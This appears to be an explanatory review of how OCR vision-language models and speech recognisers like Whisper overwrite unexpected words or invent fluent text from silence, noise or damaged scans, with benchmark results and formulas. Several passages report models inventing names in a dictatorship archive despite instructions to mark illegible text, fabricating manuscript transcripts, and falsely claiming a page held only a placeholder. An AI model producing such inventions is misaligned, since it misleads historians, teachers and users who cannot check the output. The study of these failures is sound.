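People also answer faulty questions. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people replied "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's and had been warned that some questions might contain an error. The wrong name has to resemble the right one to go unnoticed. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures, and a question about Nixon's ark fools hardly anyone. Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge, made a similar comparison when Malay Mail reported Heilig's results. He said it was not clear that people were so very different.

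The illusion is more like the question about quenching and tempering, where the error is close to something true and the rest is easy to answer, than the question about invoice fonts, whose whole point is absurd. Warnings also seem to affect people and models differently. People who expect errors still overlook Moses, so they mostly fail to recognise the error in the first place. All four models that Ahn and colleagues tested reported more faults after a hint, from 1.4 to 3.7 times as many, and recognised most of the faults when asked directly.

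## Transcribing a page: when expected words replace the written ones

A chat assistant receives a question exactly as the user typed it, but a model transcribing a page has to work out the characters from an image. It can therefore replace a nonsensical word with an expected one before anyone can judge whether the original made sense. The risk depends on how clearly the image shows the word and how improbable the word is under the model's language prior.

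### Weighing the image against the prior

The standard account of this trade-off is the noisy-channel model, which treats the image as a message that may have been distorted on its way to the reader:

$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{image})\propto P(\text{image}\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{text})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate text would explain the image. The second is the prior.

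Suppose a page contains the typing error "prbolem". The image fits this spelling 50 times better than it fits "problem", but the prior makes "problem" 10,000 times more probable. The odds are then

$$\frac{P(\text{problem}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{prbolem}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{1}{50}\times 10{,}000=200$$

"Problem" is 200 times more likely than "prbolem", although the visual evidence favours "prbolem". With a sharper scan, that evidence might be a million to 1, which would make "prbolem" 100 times more likely than "problem". "Prbolem" is the more likely reading whenever the visual evidence for it exceeds 10,000 to 1.

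The right prior depends on the document. Odds of 10,000 to 1 in favor of the expected word may suit a printed novel, but not a child's essay or a page where a dozen scrambled words have already appeared. A transcriber that updated its prior as it read such a page would soon stop correcting the words.

Neural transcribers don't necessarily compute this product. Training adjusts them to give the probability of the text directly from the image, and doesn't require them to keep the two factors separate or weigh them correctly. If their training pages contain almost no misspellings, they may learn to read anything resembling "problem" as "problem", however sharp the image is. The formula is still a standard for judging their transcriptions.

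The formula also shows why rewriting a legible word and filling a gap are different failures. For a legible word, the visual evidence should outweigh the prior. Under a blot, all candidates explain the image about equally well, so the first factor cancels out and the prior alone determines the most probable word, which is then a guess. A better scan would help with the blot, but a transcriber that overrides sharp print needs different training.

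### FaithC4: legible pages with improbable words

To test overriding on its own, Lee and colleagues needed pages that were easy to read but contained unexpected words. They built FaithC4 from web text, with 500 single pages in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They garbled some of the words by scrambling their letters or substituting similar-looking or random ones, then rendered each page in a 9-point serif font. Each version changed about 5% of the characters, or 4% to 8% of the words on a 600-word English page. The garbled text is the correct answer, so a system that restores the original spelling makes an error.

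The team tested 15 systems: eight general vision-language models, five built for OCR, and two traditional OCR programs. They asked the general models for all the text and did not mention misspellings.

Replacing letters with similar ones is partly a test of eyesight, since "rn" and "m" look the same at normal reading size. Scrambling is a cleaner test. These are the results for seven of the systems on English pages with scrambled words:

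| System | Scrambled words wrong | Share of those errors that restored the original word | All scrambled words rewritten | Other words wrong (same system on clean pages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.69% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% (0.40%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash (general) | 0.60% | 0% | 0% | 0.41% (0.35%) |
| MinerU2.5-Pro (OCR) | 1.15% | 16.16% | 0.2% | 0.93% (0.37%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (general) | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% | 2.45% (0.73%) |
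| Qwen3-VL-4B (general) | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% | 2.93% (0.40%) |
| olmOCR-2-7B (OCR) | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% | 3.76% (0.42%) |
| InternVL3.5-4B (general) | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% | 7.89% (1.34%) |

Lee and colleagues describe the figures from 0% to 58.63% as the share of perturbed words that each system rewrote. They must be shares of the errors, because the categories add up to 100% without one for correct transcription, even though olmOCR got more than 95% of the scrambled words right. Multiplying the two columns gives the approximate share of all scrambled words that each system rewrote, which is never more than about 5%. On a page with 44 scrambled words, olmOCR would silently correct about one, far fewer than 58.63% would suggest but still too many for a court exhibit.

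Lee and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of each system's language prior, which they take to be weakest in traditional OCR and strongest in general models. The English results mostly fit, but Gemini-3-Flash, a general model, did as well as Tesseract. They report the same ordering in Chinese, but their figures show that garbling affected Qwen3-VL-4B, also a general model, less than it affected Tesseract. So a strong prior does not necessarily make a model rewrite the text. Much must depend on how the model learned to weigh the prior against the image.

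One experiment suggests that strengthening the language side of a vision-language model can make it worse at document tasks. In *LINGUDISTILL*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to imitate the text-only language model from which its decoder came. Its average score on document and OCR tests fell by 26.7%, compared with 5.9% after the same amount of training without imitation. Most of these tests ask questions about images and do not require a full transcript, so the result is only indirect evidence about rewriting.

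A plain instruction also helps. When Lee and colleagues warned Qwen3-VL-4B that the page might contain scrambled words and told it not to fix them, the extra WER from scrambling fell from 2.04 to 1.07 percentage points. But its WER on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%, so the instruction is useful only for pages with many misspellings. Using a larger model did not reduce the effect of scrambling. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL made fewer errors on clean pages than the 2-billion-parameter version, but scrambling raised its WER by more, 1.88 points against 1.04.

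### Errors on the untouched words

Most of the additional errors were on intact words. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on clean pages, but 2.93% of the intact words on pages that also had scrambled ones, about seven times the rate. For olmOCR, the rate rose by a factor of nine. On a typical page with scrambled words, Qwen3-VL-4B made about two errors on those words and 16 on the intact ones. It would have made about two of those 16 errors even without the scrambling.

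A rise in WER is therefore a poor measure of rewriting. Lee and colleagues point out that systems that rewrite more also tend to make more errors on intact words, and suggest a common mechanism. That mechanism isn't obvious, since an intact word is already the expected one and the prior should favour it. Lee and colleagues classified only the errors on garbled words, so the errors on intact words could include skipped lines or misplaced words as well as wrong guesses.

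People choosing a system cannot predict this behaviour from accuracy on clean pages. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both had an error rate of 0.35% on clean pages. When pages contained scrambled words, the error rate on the intact words rose to 0.41% for Gemini and 2.18% for Qwen.

Real documents also contain strings that look random. Lee and colleagues asked systems to find product codes such as B0CNSR37BD in 150 compliance documents. Some vision-language models worked directly from the images. In the pipelines, an OCR system transcribed the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes. The best pipeline had an F1 score of 99.1% and the best direct model 93.8%, but Qwen3-VL-4B, also working directly, scored only 35.3%. The comparison favours the pipelines, because the small direct models had to both read and find the codes, whereas the pipelines used Claude to find them. Still, systems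 that lost more accuracy on FaithC4's random strings also tended to do worse here, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across 12 systems.

### Short words and similar hidden states

Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each English page in yellow and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read that word. The model rewrote 20 of 409 scrambled words (4.9%). It rewrote 6.0% of words with similar-looking letters and none with random letters, presumably because a random string doesn't resemble any particular word.

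The 20 scrambled words that the model rewrote were all short. It rewrote 8% to 10% of words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. The noisy-channel formula may explain this. Each misplaced letter is evidence against the original spelling, and a long word can have more of them. If each one counted 10 to 1 against that spelling, four would cancel a prior of 10,000 to 1 in its favor. Lee and colleagues describe a sharp cut-off between seven and eight letters, but its exact position is uncertain because only two of the rewritten words had seven letters.

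They also compared the model's internal outputs for the scrambled and original versions of each word, at the last position before the answer. The outputs were almost identical up to layer 12 of 36, then diverged. In the last layer, the average cosine similarity to the original was 0.60 for scrambled words and 0.32 for random strings. Of the 20 scrambled words the model rewrote, 19 were in the quarter with the highest similarity. The model rewrote nearly one in five words in that quarter. Yet it gave the scrambled words more attention than the originals, up to twice as much in some layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the scrambling but does not act on it.

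That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The last layer produces the output, so if the model is about to write "problem", its state there will resemble the state for "problem" whatever the reason. The resemblance is therefore partly just another sign that the model rewrote the word. The greater attention shows that the model registered the scrambling, since its processing changed, but not that it recognised a misspelling. Predicting the rewrites from a middle layer, or preventing them by changing the state there, would be stronger evidence.

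Another experiment suggests that some layers favour the literal spelling even when the final answer does not. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited photographs so that a "MOTEL" sign read "MMOTEL" and a "PULL" sign read "PULLa", and models still gave the ordinary words. The team then computed which token each layer would favour if it had to produce the answer. Layers that directed more attention to the text in the image gave less weight to the wrong token. Blending the states of the layer most focused on the text into the last layer improved scores by about 4% on a test with many meaningless strings. Within a model, more attention to the text therefore went with fewer errors, although in the study of highlighted words, more attention to a particular word did not prevent errors on that word.

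### DeepSeek-OCR: fewer visual tokens, more guessing

The formula predicts that the prior matters more when the image provides less information. DeepSeek-OCR is convenient for testing this because it compresses a page into a small number of visual tokens, with progressively more in its Tiny, Small and Base modes. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) rendered 112 English documents in their original wording and in several altered versions. One version replaced important words with absurd ones, producing text such as "breadboxed" and "whispers of the Squeaker". Others swapped letters or replaced the whole text with random mixed-case strings.

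| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base | PaddleOCR-v5 (traditional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% | 94.4% |
| Absurd words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% | not tested |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% | not tested |
| Random strings | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% | 89.5% |

Absurd words lowered Tiny's OCR precision by 11 percentage points but Base's by less than one, as the formula predicts. The errors also look like guesses. DeepSeek-OCR turned "Squeaker" into "Square", "ayreadl" into "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected". "Expected" is neither the word on the page nor the original word, so it would be wrong even for someone who wanted the spelling corrected.

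Liang and colleagues conclude from the random strings that most of the accuracy of the compressed modes comes from linguistic guessing, but the drop from 88% to 20% has another possible explanation. English is so redundant that, by Claude Shannon's estimate, each letter of text carries about one bit of information, whereas a letter drawn at random from both cases carries 5.7. A fixed number of visual tokens may be too small to hold a page of random letters, in which case the encoder loses the information before it reaches the decoder. Compression can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a large general model, also fell from 98.7% to 56.8%.

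Not all end-to-end models, which go straight from image to text, did so badly. The larger version of MonkeyOCR kept 80.0% precision on random strings, not far below PaddleOCR. Knowing that a system is end-to-end is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave.

### Greek and Arabic editions

Both studies of garbled English used freshly rendered pages. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) also used 90 pages of Ancient Greek and 3,197 lines of Arabic scanned from real books. It compared five vision-language models with two traditional programs by character error rate (CER), which is like WER but counts characters instead of words.

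On the scans, neither kind of system was consistently more accurate. The traditional program Kraken, trained on similar books, had the lowest median CER in Arabic (3.1%) and tied with the vision-language model LightOnOCR for the lowest in Greek (4.1%). Tesseract, also a traditional program, did worse than most of the vision-language models in Greek and all of them in Arabic. But the two kinds of system made different errors. When a vision-language model misread the letters of an Arabic word, the result was a real word 44.5% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Kraken. Readers are less likely to notice an error that forms a real word. Only the vision-language models got stuck repeating words or wrote Latin letters in the middle of Arabic lines.

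The team then garbled clean text and rendered it. Shuffling all the words in each sentence raised the median CER by at most 1.7 points. Rearranging the letters raised it by 11 to 42 points for the vision-language models and by 3 to 6 for the traditional programs. The models cope with a sentence that makes no sense as long as its words are intact, so they are less likely to rewrite word salad than misspellings. DeepSeek-OCR's Base mode also lost more accuracy from swapped letters than from absurd words.

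The traditional programs also got worse when the letters changed places, so they may rely on expectations to some extent. Most still have a structural advantage. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) describes a recogniser that works from successive slices of the image and doesn't predict each character from the text it has already written. In the paper's examples, it reproduces deliberate misspellings that vision-language models correct.

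To find out whether fluent errors really come from ignoring the image, Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much the image contributed to each token $t$:

$$\text{gain}(t)=\log p(t\mid\text{image, prompt})-\log p(t\mid\text{prompt})$$

Each probability also depends on the text written so far. A gain near zero means the model would have written much the same thing without the image. When olmOCR replaced a Greek word with a different one, the median gain was 0.17, so the image made the token only about 1.2 times as probable. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the median was 1.97, which made the token about seven times as probable. One model can therefore make this sort of error because it follows the prior, and another because it misreads the image. A low gain alone doesn't reveal an error, because correct Greek tokens also had low gains, since much of a text is easy to predict from what comes before.

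If the prior is too strong, one can try to correct for it. A method called M3ID runs the model with and without the image and combines the results:

$$(1+w)\log p(t\mid\text{image})-w\log p(t)$$

Substituting the noisy-channel formula and dropping a constant turns this into $(1+w)\log p(\text{image}\mid t)+\log p(t)$, so the visual evidence counts $1+w$ times and the prior once. The team used a maximum $w$ of 0.5, which would raise the visual evidence for "prbolem" from 50 to 1 to about 354 to 1. That is still far short of the prior's 10,000 to 1 against it, and $w$ would have to be about 1.36 to change the outcome.

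M3ID lowered the two Qwen models' CER by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but raised it by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic. Another method, which contrasts the image with a noisy copy of it, helped in Arabic and had no significant effect in Greek. So far no general setting makes a model rely on the page, so anyone who uses such a correction has to test it on the script and model in question.

### Filling in what cannot be read

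When characters are missing, a model should leave a gap or mark one. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test this with KIE-HVQA, a set of 400 questions about identity cards, receipts, prescriptions and similar documents. They blurred or covered parts of the answers and labelled every character as clear, damaged but recognisable, or unrecognisable. If dirt half covers the "e" in "Beautiful" and completely hides the "ti", a model should include the "e" and leave a space for the "ti". People could easily supply those two letters, but filling in a passport number the same way would produce a false one.

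The score is the similarity between a model's answer and the correct one, averaged over the clear characters, the unclear ones and the final text. GPT-4o scored 30.2%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0%. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 58.1% after He and colleagues trained it, first on worked examples and then with rewards for treating each kind of character correctly. Its results on three ordinary OCR tests hardly changed.

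The low scores don't measure how often the models invented text. GPT-4o scored only 22.8% on the clear characters, lower than on the unclear ones. It could probably read the clear characters but had trouble with the unfamiliar task of sorting characters by legibility, which the trained model had practised. Comparing trained models gives better evidence. The score on unclear characters was 44.2% when training rewarded only the clear ones, and 61.3% with all the rewards. Models can therefore learn to treat damaged characters differently when training rewards them for it, but ordinary OCR training does little to reward this.

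A model can also invent text when the page is undamaged, if the page holds too much text for the encoder. Liang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-OCR images of longer and longer parts of a story about a phonograph. At 2,500 tokens, the transcript was nearly perfect. At 3,000, the opening became "The growth of the Internet has run like a sawmilling machine". At 8,000, the model wrote that the text was a placeholder for an image and held nothing relevant to the article. That was false, since the page was full of text, though it sounds like a warning about the input.

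### A low error rate over invented names

The most worrying examples come from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Historians and human rights investigators use it to identify victims and reconstruct what happened to them, so the names in it matter a great deal. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested OCR systems on 175 of its documents, scanned from damaged microfilm.

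By the usual measures, vision-language models did much better than traditional programs. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had a median CER of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best traditional program. But its mean CER was 11.17%, slightly above docTR's 10.23%, because it transcribed a few pages extremely badly.

The models had instructions to preserve the spelling, not to invent missing text, and to write "[ilegible]" where they could not read something, but most of them produced plausible words for an unreadable patch of the microfilm. These words differed between models, which suggests that they came from the models' priors. Comparing two models' transcriptions could therefore expose some inventions. In lists of names, models added people who were not there, even where the print was clear. They also replaced some names and countries with different ones, mostly in legible text.

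Such errors barely change CER. If a page has 2,000 characters, replacing a ten-letter surname changes at most ten of them, or 0.5%. A program that misread ten scattered letters would get the same score, but a historian could correct most of those errors by eye. The false name has no visible sign of error, and a search for the real person will miss the page.

The models also corrected spelling inconsistently. Qwen changed "avejas" to the correct Spanish "abejas" (bees) but left "permamentes" as it was. So a researcher who finds some original errors in a transcript can't conclude that all of them survived. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these failures rather than rates, so their study shows that such failures happen at a low CER but not how often.

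### Results for frontier models

For privacy reasons, Gardella and colleagues used only models they could run on their own machines. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) tested larger commercial models on medieval court manuscripts in December 2025. GPT 5.1 declined to transcribe longer cases, and when asked for just the first lines, it invented a text unrelated to the manuscript. Grok 4.1 also invented a text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to try, which is the most useful of these responses for someone who can't check the result. Gemini 3 Pro kept its word error rate below 30% on three cases, returned nothing for two and failed badly on others. Its predecessor hadn't produced a reasonable transcript of any case.

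Gemini 3 Pro also did best in *METATR* (2026), which compared systems on many kinds of document in several languages. The model's CER was 17.6% on print and 28.5% on handwriting, much higher than the rates for clean modern pages, so even a leading model had many opportunities to guess. The developers have since released stronger models. The change from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 suggests that newer models read difficult pages better, and Gemini-3-Flash's results on FaithC4 suggest that they can also rewrite less. But a model that reads better won't necessarily be better at flagging its guesses. As the remaining errors become rarer and more fluent, people will have less reason to look for them.

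### When a corrected transcript is wanted

Even if the scan is perfect, the text on a page can differ from what was meant, as when a writer puts "prbolem" for "problem". Someone who wants to search a box of old letters or have a menu read aloud is better off with "problem", but an editor, a lawyer or a linguist studying spelling needs to know what was written. A system can serve both groups by giving the literal text with the correction beside it, as scholarly editors have long done.

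In education, a model that corrects a student's work while transcribing it can remove the errors a teacher is looking for. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) reports that a model hallucinated a correct answer from a rotated photograph of a student's work, and a teacher would have no reason to question the resulting mark. Models can also produce mathematical notation that bears no relation to the page. In *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR had a character error rate of 155% on single-line handwritten formulas, which is possible only if it added many characters that were not there.

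Many OCR pipelines end with a language model that corrects the transcript. It is meant to remove the machine's errors and keep the writer's, but it can't distinguish them if it receives only the text. When Karamolegkou and colleagues tried this, correction significantly improved four of seven systems in Greek and made six of seven worse in Arabic. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) reports the same problem in speech transcription, where such correctors introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the transcripts that had been right.

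If the corrector is given the original image, it can check whether an odd word is really on the page. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) reports that this helps with handwritten Urdu, but only under some conditions. But the corrector is also a vision-language model, so it can replace an odd word that is on the page.

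## Transcribing sound: how fluent text comes out of noise and silence

Recordings often contain silence, because people pause and microphones keep running after everyone has left. The correct transcript of silence is empty, so any word a speech recogniser produces there is a hallucination, and researchers can identify it without a reference transcript. Most of the research on this failure concerns OpenAI's Whisper. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counts about 4.6 million downloads a month for the large-v3 version and notes that developers have trained several other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts.

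### Thirty seconds without speech

Suppose a microphone records an empty room for ten seconds. Whisper pads the recording to 30 seconds, and the encoder turns it into 1,500 vectors, the same number it produces for 30 seconds of conversation. These vectors may well encode that nobody spoke, but the decoder still has to act on that information.

The decoder starts from a token that marks the beginning of a transcript. According to Radford and colleagues, it first predicts the language, and the no-speech token is one of the options at this point. OpenAI's transcription program records that token's probability and has the decoder write a transcript anyway. The first token of text comes after the tokens for the language and the task, and usually a timestamp. The transcript is empty only if the decoder produces the end marker in place of that first text token. The other options are all pieces of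 text, and since the audio favours none of them, which is most probable depends largely on the language prior.

If the decoder picks "Thanks", then "for" and "watching" follow easily, because they are likely after "Thanks" whatever the audio contains.

In a longer recording, the program moves the 30-second window along and, by default, gives the decoder the text of the previous window as context. This helps with names and unfinished sentences, but an invented sentence can also influence the transcription of the next window.

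### Subtitles in the training data

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that came with transcripts. They paired each 30-second segment with the part of the transcript covering that time. Subtitles often contain words that nobody says, such as a translator's credit over the closing music. A segment like this trains the decoder to write a credit when the audio is music.

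Early versions of Whisper had a similar fault. They inserted speakers' names, almost always the wrong ones, because many training transcripts included names that a listener could rarely infer from 30 seconds of sound. Radford and colleagues stopped this by briefly training the models on transcripts without names. However, Whisper still produced subtitle credits. In one conversation in *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), it ended the transcript with "Untertitel von" ("Subtitles by") and a name.

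OpenAI has not published the training data, so the main evidence for this explanation is the wording of the phrases. An experiment by Frieske and Shi adds some support. They trained recognisers on 360 hours of audiobooks, plus about 8% of recordings deliberately paired with the wrong transcripts. When many different recordings shared the same few wrong transcripts, the recogniser produced those transcripts for unrelated speech. Hallucinations made up about 8% of its output on the test sets, compared with 1% to 2% for recognisers trained on other kinds of mismatch. A credit that appears over many different pieces of music similarly pairs one wrong transcript with many recordings.

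Other systems produce similar phrases. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives an example in which 11 audio-language models were asked what the speaker says in a recording of white noise. Six output made-up speech, including "and subscribe for more videos!" from Phi-4-Multimodal, "Thank you for watching!" from MiMo-Audio and "She asked if I had seen the movie." from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only two described the noise. The question presupposes a speaker, so this is partly a failure to reject a false premise. A single clip also can't show how common the problem is.

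### Whisper's safeguards and their default values

OpenAI's program checks each window after the decoder has written its text. The thresholds are the same in the paper by Radford and colleagues and in the documentation of the code on Mintlify:

| Measure | Default threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | −1.0 | Below it, the attempt has failed and the decoder tries again |
| Compression ratio | 2.4 | Above it, the attempt has failed and the decoder tries again |
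| No-speech probability | 0.6 | Above it, the program discards the window as silent, but only if the average log probability is also below −1.0 |

The average log probability is the average surprisal per token with the sign reversed. A value of −1.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. The compression ratio measures how much the program gzip can shrink the text. Repetitive text shrinks a lot, so a high ratio suggests looping. Each new attempt uses a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The temperature starts at 0, where the decoder always takes the most probable token, and rises in steps of 0.2 to 1.

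For comparison, OpenAI's *Create transcription*, a reference page for developers, gives the example of an ordinary sentence about a popular beach. The sentence passes all the checks easily, with an average log probability of −0.29, a compression ratio of 1.24 and a no-speech probability of 0.01.

The weakness is in the last row of the table. Suppose a silent window has a no-speech probability of 0.95, and the decoder writes "Thanks for watching!" The first word had a probability of only 0.01, but the other three tokens and the end marker had 0.95 each. The average log probability is then

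$$\frac{\ln 0.01+4\ln 0.95}{5}\approx -0.96$$

This is just above −1.0, so the program keeps the sentence, even though the no-speech probability strongly indicated silence. The program discards invented text only when the model gave its words a low probability. Stock phrases pass this test easily because each word makes the next one predictable.

Radford and colleagues required both conditions because they found that the no-speech probability alone did not reliably identify silence, so a program that relied on it would sometimes delete real speech. Adding the combined rule lowered the average WER on seven collections of long recordings from 10.6% to 10.2%. But those recordings are full of speech, so they are a poor test of what happens in long silences.

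The rule also doesn't cover loops. Under a correction to OpenAI's code, recorded in SemanticDiff's *Bugfix*, a window counts as silent only if the attempt failed on log probability, and not if it failed on compression ratio. A confident loop over silence therefore leads to more attempts, any of which may produce fluent, invented text that passes. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, offers none of the three thresholds.

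### Invented sentences in recordings of people with aphasia

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to the problem with *Careless Whisper*. They ran the 2023 version of Whisper on more than 13,000 short segments from AphasiaBank, a research archive of speech by people with aphasia and a control group. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio. They classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, a category that covers violent content, false associations between people or things, and false claims to authority.

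In one case, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added several sentences about a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people.

The rate was higher for speakers with aphasia, at 1.9% according to *Psychotic Whisper*, a post about the study on the linguistics blog Language Log. If inventions were independent, an interview of 100 segments would have a 15% chance of containing none at this rate, and a 37% chance at a rate of 1%. They probably cluster in noisy recordings, which would leave more interviews free of them. Koenecke and colleagues found that inventions were more common when a larger share of the recording contained no voice, and long pauses are common in aphasia. This association fits the silent-window explanation but doesn't prove it, because disordered speech is also harder to transcribe.

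They also ran 187 segments through recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But these were segments on which Whisper had failed, and another recogniser might fail on different ones. Even closely related models fail on different clips. When Zolkepli collected clips on which large-v3 got stuck in a loop, the turbo version of the same model looped on only 17.2% of them.

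*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper, retrained for verbatim transcription, that did better on the same recordings. It produced no harmful inventions, although it got stuck repeating text on ten of them. Its developers removed the repetitions by deleting words that lasted less than 50 milliseconds.

Invented text can also fit the conversation around it. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?*, Whisper invented sentences in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. When one speaker was describing her mother's death, Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much."

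### A test with 301,317 sounds

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper on audio without speech. They collected 301,317 audio files, mostly from AudioSet, a collection of labelled clips from YouTube. They excluded files with labels for voices, singing or music, and added silence and artificial noise of various lengths. Whisper large-v3 produced words or numbers for 40.3% of the files.

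The ten most common outputs made up about half of the hallucinations, with "thank you" accounting for 24.8% and "thanks for watching" for 10.3%. Rarer ones included "subtitles by the amara org community" and "i m not sure what i m doing here".

The kind of sound made a moderate difference, with rates ranging from 31.4% for background environments to 48.9% for sounds with no clear source. Length mattered more. When the team cut or extended 200 files to set lengths, Whisper produced text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. Fewer than a third of the resulting hallucinations matched the text Whisper had produced for the original file, so it is not simply mishearing a particular noise as a particular phrase.

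They also added sounds before or after 80 short speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. One second of added sound caused detectable hallucinations in 0.3% of cases, and 30 seconds caused them in 44.5%. Silence caused hallucinations nearly as often as noise, with average rates of 17.1% and 21.1%.

Other studies report much higher rates for the same model. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) found that large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips in UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds. They counted any output, while Barański and colleagues ignored output that was only punctuation. *AURA* (2026) reports its results both ways for this reason. On Zolkepli's 42 clips of room tone and similar noise, large-v3 produced output for every clip but words for only 61.9% of them.

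Punctuation can't explain the whole difference, because 55.2% of the city sounds were transcribed as the word "so". The safeguards may explain much of the rest. Barański and colleagues kept most of OpenAI's default settings, so the program probably discarded some windows as silent.

Zolkepli also reports that OpenAI's models produced words for nearly all of 4,421 real clips in which a voice detector found no speech. This figure is less informative than it looks because Zolkepli had searched for clips without speech on which large-v3 produced words, so that model's score follows from how the clips were chosen.

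### The bag of hallucinations

Because the same phrases recur, a program can delete them. Barański and colleagues built a list, which they call a bag of hallucinations, from outputs that appeared more than four times in their test. They excluded common English phrases by dropping any that a simple language model gave a log probability of −10 or higher. The list therefore includes "Thanks for watching" (−13.3) but not "Thank you" (−9.2), although "Thank you" made up a quarter of all the hallucinations.

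Their program first removes loops and then deletes every phrase on the list. They compared it with voice activity detectors, which cut out stretches without speech before Whisper processes the recording. The test combined the 80 speech recordings with new sounds:

| Treatment | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| WebRTC voice detector | 68.3% |
| Whisper's optional setting for skipping silences of over 20 seconds | 39.8% |
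| Removing loops and listed phrases | 17.1% |
| Silero voice detector | 8.0% |
| Silero, then removing loops and listed phrases | 6.5% |

The filter works well here, and it still helps when used after a good detector. The paper also reports that the filter reduced detected hallucinations to 0.0%, but this was inevitable, because the paper counts an output as a hallucination only if it loops or contains a listed phrase. Detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Silero classified only 61% of clips of everyday sounds correctly.

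The WER figures are a poor measure of the harm done by deleting phrases that someone really said, because people reading short sentences aloud rarely thank their viewers, as video presenters often do. Zolkepli compared transcripts with a much longer list of 40,891 phrases. On the clips without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry, but so did about a fifth of the outputs on clips with speech. A program that deleted every match would remove a lot of real speech, unless it was used only on clips already known to contain none.

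To avoid this, Barański and colleagues suggest checking a suspicious phrase by aligning its speech sounds with the recording. If the sounds fit poorly or would have to be implausibly long or short, the model probably invented the phrase. This check takes more computation.

### Which parts of the network are responsible

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in Whisper's decoder. Each of its 32 layers has 20 self-attention heads, units that draw on the text written so far. The team numbered the heads in each layer, then disabled all the heads that shared a number together. Disabling the heads under three of these numbers had the largest effect, so the paper's "three heads" are 96 of the decoder's 640. The team then retrained only these heads, on noise paired with empty transcripts.

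| Version of large-v3 | Noise clips with text | WER on clear speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| Three heads per layer disabled | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Four heads per layer disabled | 28.91% | 15.87% |
| Three heads per layer retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% |

Retraining the heads worked well in practice, because the model then produced much less text from noise and transcribed speech almost as well as before. Disabling the heads shows that they help produce text when there is no speech, but not that the invented text originates in them, because they also contribute to ordinary transcription and the team did not disable random sets of 96 heads for comparison. The team describes the heads with the other 12 numbers as robust because disabling them raised the hallucination rate, but that rate was already 99.97% and could rise by only 0.03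 percentage points.

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, studied the encoder instead, in two recognisers other than Whisper. One is a CTC model, which assigns a piece of text or a blank to each slice of sound without using its earlier output. When Wang and colleagues tested this model earlier on the city sounds, it produced text for only 13.52% of them. The other, an RNN-T model, has a small component that keeps track of the text so far.

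Sayed and colleagues bypassed one encoder block at a time, passing its input straight to the next stage, and counted the transcripts that diverged from the reference. In most cases, diverging meant sharing no four-word sequence with the reference. Bypassing a middle block raised the share of such transcripts by at most 8.5 percentage points. Bypassing the last block raised it by 94 to 99 points in the CTC model and 42 to 88 points in the RNN-T model, depending on recording conditions.

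The output was not fluent, however. After the last block was bypassed, the CTC model mostly wrote garbled text such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter", and the RNN-T model nearly always repeated itself. A language model judged 354 transcripts from the various interventions and found no fluent invention. Only 120 of them came from bypassing the last block, so the true rate for that intervention could still be up to about 2.5%.

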